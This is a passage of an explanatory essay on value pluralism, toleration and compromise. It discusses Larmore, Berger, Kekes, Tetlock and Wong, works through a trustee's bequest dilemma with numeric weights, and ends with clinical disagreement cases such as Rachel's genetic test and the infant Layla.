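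In *Value Pluralism and Liberal Politics*, Talisse (2011) denies both that pluralism is the best account of value and that it provides a powerful case for liberalism. In *Pluralism, Relativism, and Liberalism*, Moore (2009) examines arguments for liberalism and for a *modus vivendi*, in which groups with different values agree on terms for living together peacefully. Gray favours a *modus vivendi*, but his own objection applies to it, because peace is also one value among many, and some people have ranked independence or honour above it.

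Boutland (2017) summarises an objection shared by Gray, Talisse and Moore: if values are incommensurable, pluralism cannot support any particular values, including liberal ones. This is a good objection to deriving liberalism from pluralism, but a pluralist can still be a liberal. Even without a general ranking, a pluralist can judge that liberty matters most in a particular case. Berlin accepted trade-offs between liberty and other values, but thought preserving a minimum of liberty was a priority. He defended that minimum partly by appealing to human nature, arguing that depriving people of certain basic rights dehumanises them.

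Crowder has changed his mind about whether pluralism supports liberalism. He denied it in a 1994 paper, to which Berlin and Williams replied in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994). He later argued that liberalism follows from pluralism alone, and now thinks that it follows only under modern conditions. If his latest view is right, the argument also needs a premise about modern societies. An obvious candidate is that their members disagree about how to live, and know that they do.

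Talisse prefers to say that some conflicts of value are undecidable at present, and that further argument or information might resolve them. In a later book, Talisse recommends a politics in which citizens keep arguing freely about such conflicts. The possibility of resolving them is a good reason to protect free speech and keep listening, but it gives less reason for restraint to someone who justifiably thinks that a particular question has already been settled.

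### Disagreement as a fact about people

Charles Larmore, a political philosopher, thinks that liberals should not rely on value pluralism at all. In *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement* (1994), he separates two ideas that are often both called "pluralism". Value pluralism is a contested claim about what is valuable, while reasonable disagreement is the fact that people tend to reach different views about how to live, even when they think carefully and talk in good faith.

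Reasonable people also disagree about whether value pluralism is true. A government that defended toleration by appealing to pluralism would rely on a doctrine that many citizens reject, including those who believe every real good comes from God and fits into a single plan. Larmore wants a defence of toleration that these citizens can accept too.

Disagreement alone is not a reason for restraint, since a government could respond to it by silencing dissenters. Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, therefore adds a principle of respect for persons, who can think and act on the basis of reasons. A government that relies only on threats uses this ability, because people must see that they have reason to fear punishment. But it treats their reasoning only as a means to obedience, without considering whether they have reason to accept the rule itself. Larmore concludes that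 respecting people requires basic coercive rules to be as justifiable to them as to those who impose them.

On this account, the reason for restraint is respect for other people, and what respect requires depends on what people disagree about. If everyone in a society shared a religion, they might be able to justify laws to one another by appealing to it. People who disagree about religion have to look for other grounds, but they can do so without believing in plural values or doubting their own faith.

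*Should Political Liberals Uphold Universal Values?* objects that reasonable people also disagree about the supposed common ground. Larmore can reply that he means an idealised agreement among people who reason well and already respect one another, so a zealot who wants to impose his religion on everyone has no veto. Larmore also says that the duty of respect does not depend on people agreeing to it. His position is consistent, but a citizen who rejects the duty may then have to obey rules that nobody can justify to him on his own terms.

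Berger (2015), in *Genuine Value Pluralism and the Foundations of Liberalism*, asks why disagreement about the good life should lead to toleration when disagreement about climate change does not. Many people deny that humans are warming the planet, but governments can still look for the truth and act on it. Berger thinks the difference is that people who choose different lives may be pursuing different real goods, whereas people who deny a scientific fact are wrong.

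Larmore could answer that a government can defend a carbon tax to sceptics with the kinds of evidence they accept about medicines and bridges, but has no similar way to defend a compulsory creed. This seems right for religion, but is less clear for disputes such as abortion, in which both sides appeal to widely shared ideas about harm and rights. Respect gives people a reason not to impose their values even on those they think mistaken. Berger's point is still a useful supplement because, if pluralism is true, some of those people may not be mistaken.

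Larmore applies his principle mainly to constitutional principles, and allows majorities to decide many ordinary questions, sometimes on contested grounds. His principle also concerns coercion, and a trustee who buys the medicine does not force the villagers to do anything. They can complain that the trustee broke a promise to them, but that objection is not about coercion.

### Opponents who are not wicked

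John Kekes, a philosopher who shares Gray's doubts about liberalism, argued in *The Morality of Pluralism* (1993) that pluralists can explain a conflict without supposing that their opponents are wicked. Someone who thinks that one value always comes first has to explain why other people don't put it first, and may decide that they are stupid or corrupt. But a pluralist campaigning to close a polluting factory can see that the workers who oppose her are trying to support their families, which she also thinks is important.

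Monists can be charitable too, since a utilitarian may believe that her opponents are honestly mistaken about the consequences. Pluralism doesn't excuse an owner who hides evidence that the factory is poisoning people, or require the campaigner to stop trying to close it. But since the campaigner recognises what the workers stand to lose, she has reason to demand retraining or compensation for them as well as closure.

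In *A Value Pluralism Model of Ideological Reasoning* (1986), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied whether conflicts between values affect how people reason. He asked people to rank values by importance and to write down their thoughts on six policy questions. Each question set two of the values against each other, as a question about surveillance might set freedom against national security. Tetlock scored how far each answer recognised different considerations and connected them. People's reasoning was most complex when they ranked both conflicting values highly and close together. Which of the two values they ranked higher best predicted which policy they supported. So people who felt a conflict tended to see more sides of the question, but they could still take a position.

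In 1994, Tetlock and two colleagues found a similar pattern in the writings and speeches of American politicians before the Civil War. Moderates who would tolerate slavery where it already existed, but not its spread, reasoned in more complex ways than abolitionists. This finding gives Tetlock's model some support from very different material. It is also a clear reason not to treat complex reasoning as a sign of being right, because the abolitionists were right about slavery.

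Other experiments test beliefs about whether morality is objective. In *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation* (2013), Liane Young and A. J. Durwin describe a street canvasser for a children's charity who asked some passers-by whether they agreed that some things are simply right or wrong wherever you come from. The canvasser asked others whether they agreed that morals depend on culture and have no absolute answers. People who heard the first question were twice as likely to donate as those who heard the second or neither. In an online experiment, people who had considered the objective view also said they would give more.

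Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported related results the same year in *Exposure to Moral Relativism Compromises Moral Behavior*. People who read a relativist argument for tolerating a controversial cultural practice were more likely to cheat in a prize raffle than people who read an argument that the practice was absolutely wrong. In a second experiment, people who read an absolutist definition of morality were less willing to consider petty theft than people who read a relativist one.

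These results deserve some caution. Young and Durwin's canvasser both asked the opening question and requested the money, so a slight difference in manner could have affected donations. Brief prompts like these have also proved unreliable in other studies. In a 2008 experiment, people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion, but most later attempts to reproduce the effect failed.

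Even if the effects are real, they concern relativism, not pluralism. Berlin believed that values are both plural and objective, so he could have answered yes to the canvasser's first question. Neither pair of experiments measured how people treat those who disagree with them, and a person might give generously to charity and still be intolerant. No experiment of this kind can establish what people ought to do. If belief in objective morality makes people kinder, that may be a reason to encourage the belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is true or that anyone should defer to an opponent.

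### Compromise without doubt

The philosopher David Wong argues that people should value accommodation, by which he means keeping constructive, non-coercive relations with people whose moral beliefs conflict with their own. Serious moral disagreement occurs in every society, including close-knit ones, so Wong thinks any adequate morality must help people live with it. Other values can outweigh accommodation. Wong does not need it to have guaranteed priority, so Gray's objection is less of a threat to his view than to Galston's.

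Accommodation can give even a confident trustee a reason to split the bequest. Suppose the trustee is sure that welfare has a weight of 0.7 and fidelity 0.3, so that buying the medicine scores 70 and splitting the money scores 60. The trustee should still split the money if doing so would preserve good relations with the villagers and those relations are worth more than 10 points. If welfare's weight were 0.9, the medicine would score 90 and splitting would still score 60, so good relations would have to be worth more than 30 points. Splitting the money wouldn't be hedging in either case, because the trustee has no doubt about the weights.

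People may also compromise because someone else has a right to a say. Suppose the bequest has two trustees with equal authority. One is certain that only welfare counts, and the other that only fidelity does. If they toss a coin to decide who controls the money, each expects an average score of 50 by their own standard. If they split the money, each expects a score of 60. Both can therefore accept the split while still thinking the other is completely wrong. If the split scored only 45, both would prefer the coin toss.

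A single trustee with equal credence in the two views would also split the money, but for a different reason, which would disappear if the trustee found conclusive evidence that only welfare counts. If one of two co-trustees found the same evidence, that trustee could try to persuade the other but would have no right to take over the decision. If the other resigned, however, the remaining trustee could buy the medicine without having learned anything new about ethics.

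The doubtful trustee can also work out a compromise alone, whereas a co-trustee has to talk to the others. Unlike the imaginary delegates in a moral parliament, real people can object that nobody consulted them. They have a right to a say, but that doesn't entitle them to a share of the result. If two of three trustees voted for the medicine, the third, who favored the library, would have had a say even though the library got nothing.

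It can be hard to decide who has such a right. The trustee's promise gives the villagers a special claim to be heard. The patients received no promise, but they have the most to lose. A compromise between the trustee and the villagers could easily ignore the patients, which may be unfair to them.

### Disagreement in the clinic

Doctors and nurses often have to act when the people they care for hold conflicting values. In *Moral craft*, Parker (2025) imagines a woman named Rachel, whose mother died young of breast cancer. Rachel wants a genetic test to find out whether she has inherited the risk. Her identical twin, Michelle, strongly opposes the test because any result would also apply to Michelle, who does not want to know her own risk.

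Parker recommends starting with what he calls moral work. A counsellor might talk to each sister separately, help them talk to each other and give them time to reflect. This resembles Wong's accommodation, and the counsellor can do it while being sure what to do if the talks fail. Parker notes that, in the health systems he knows, Rachel would get the test. Michelle's wish still matters, and may give Rachel and the counsellor a reason to take care that she does not learn the result.

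In another of Parker's cases, a premature baby named Layla has had a brain haemorrhage and needs a ventilator. Her doctors expect her to have profound impairments if she survives. Her father, Stefan, believes all life is sacred and wants treatment to continue. Her mother, Marina, gives more weight to quality of life and thinks it would be kinder to let Layla die. Each parent can recognise that the other is moved by love for Layla, as Kekes would hope, but the doctors still have to either continue ventilation or stop it.

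Parker discusses a proposal by Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu for cases in which clinicians also disagree. They draw on the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby with a rare genetic condition. His parents wanted to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment, but his hospital went to court to stop them because it believed the treatment would prolong his suffering with no realistic chance of success. Wilkinson and Savulescu argue that clinicians should not have to reach a consensus before providing or limiting treatment. Under their proposal, a lawful course may go ahead if at least one team member who knows the facts supports it after proper reflection and discussion, and is willing to take over the patient's care.

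This rule is a little like probabilism, which let a merchant rely on a respectable opinion even when other authorities disagreed. The requirements for reflection and personal responsibility make the rule harder to abuse, since a doctor must be prepared to carry out the treatment, not just approve it. Parker takes the proposal as evidence that people can make reasoned decisions without a master value. It shows how a hospital could act without first deciding which value matters most, but a monist who expected doctors to make mistakes could support the same rule.

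The rule is less helpful for Layla. If one of her doctors would continue treatment and another would withdraw it, the rule allows both, but her parents want opposite things and someone still has to choose. Respect for the parents is a reason to hear them both and explain the decision to each, but it cannot require the doctors to do what both of them want. Layla cannot speak for herself, and a compromise that satisfied both her parents, such as another month on the ventilator, could still be bad for her.
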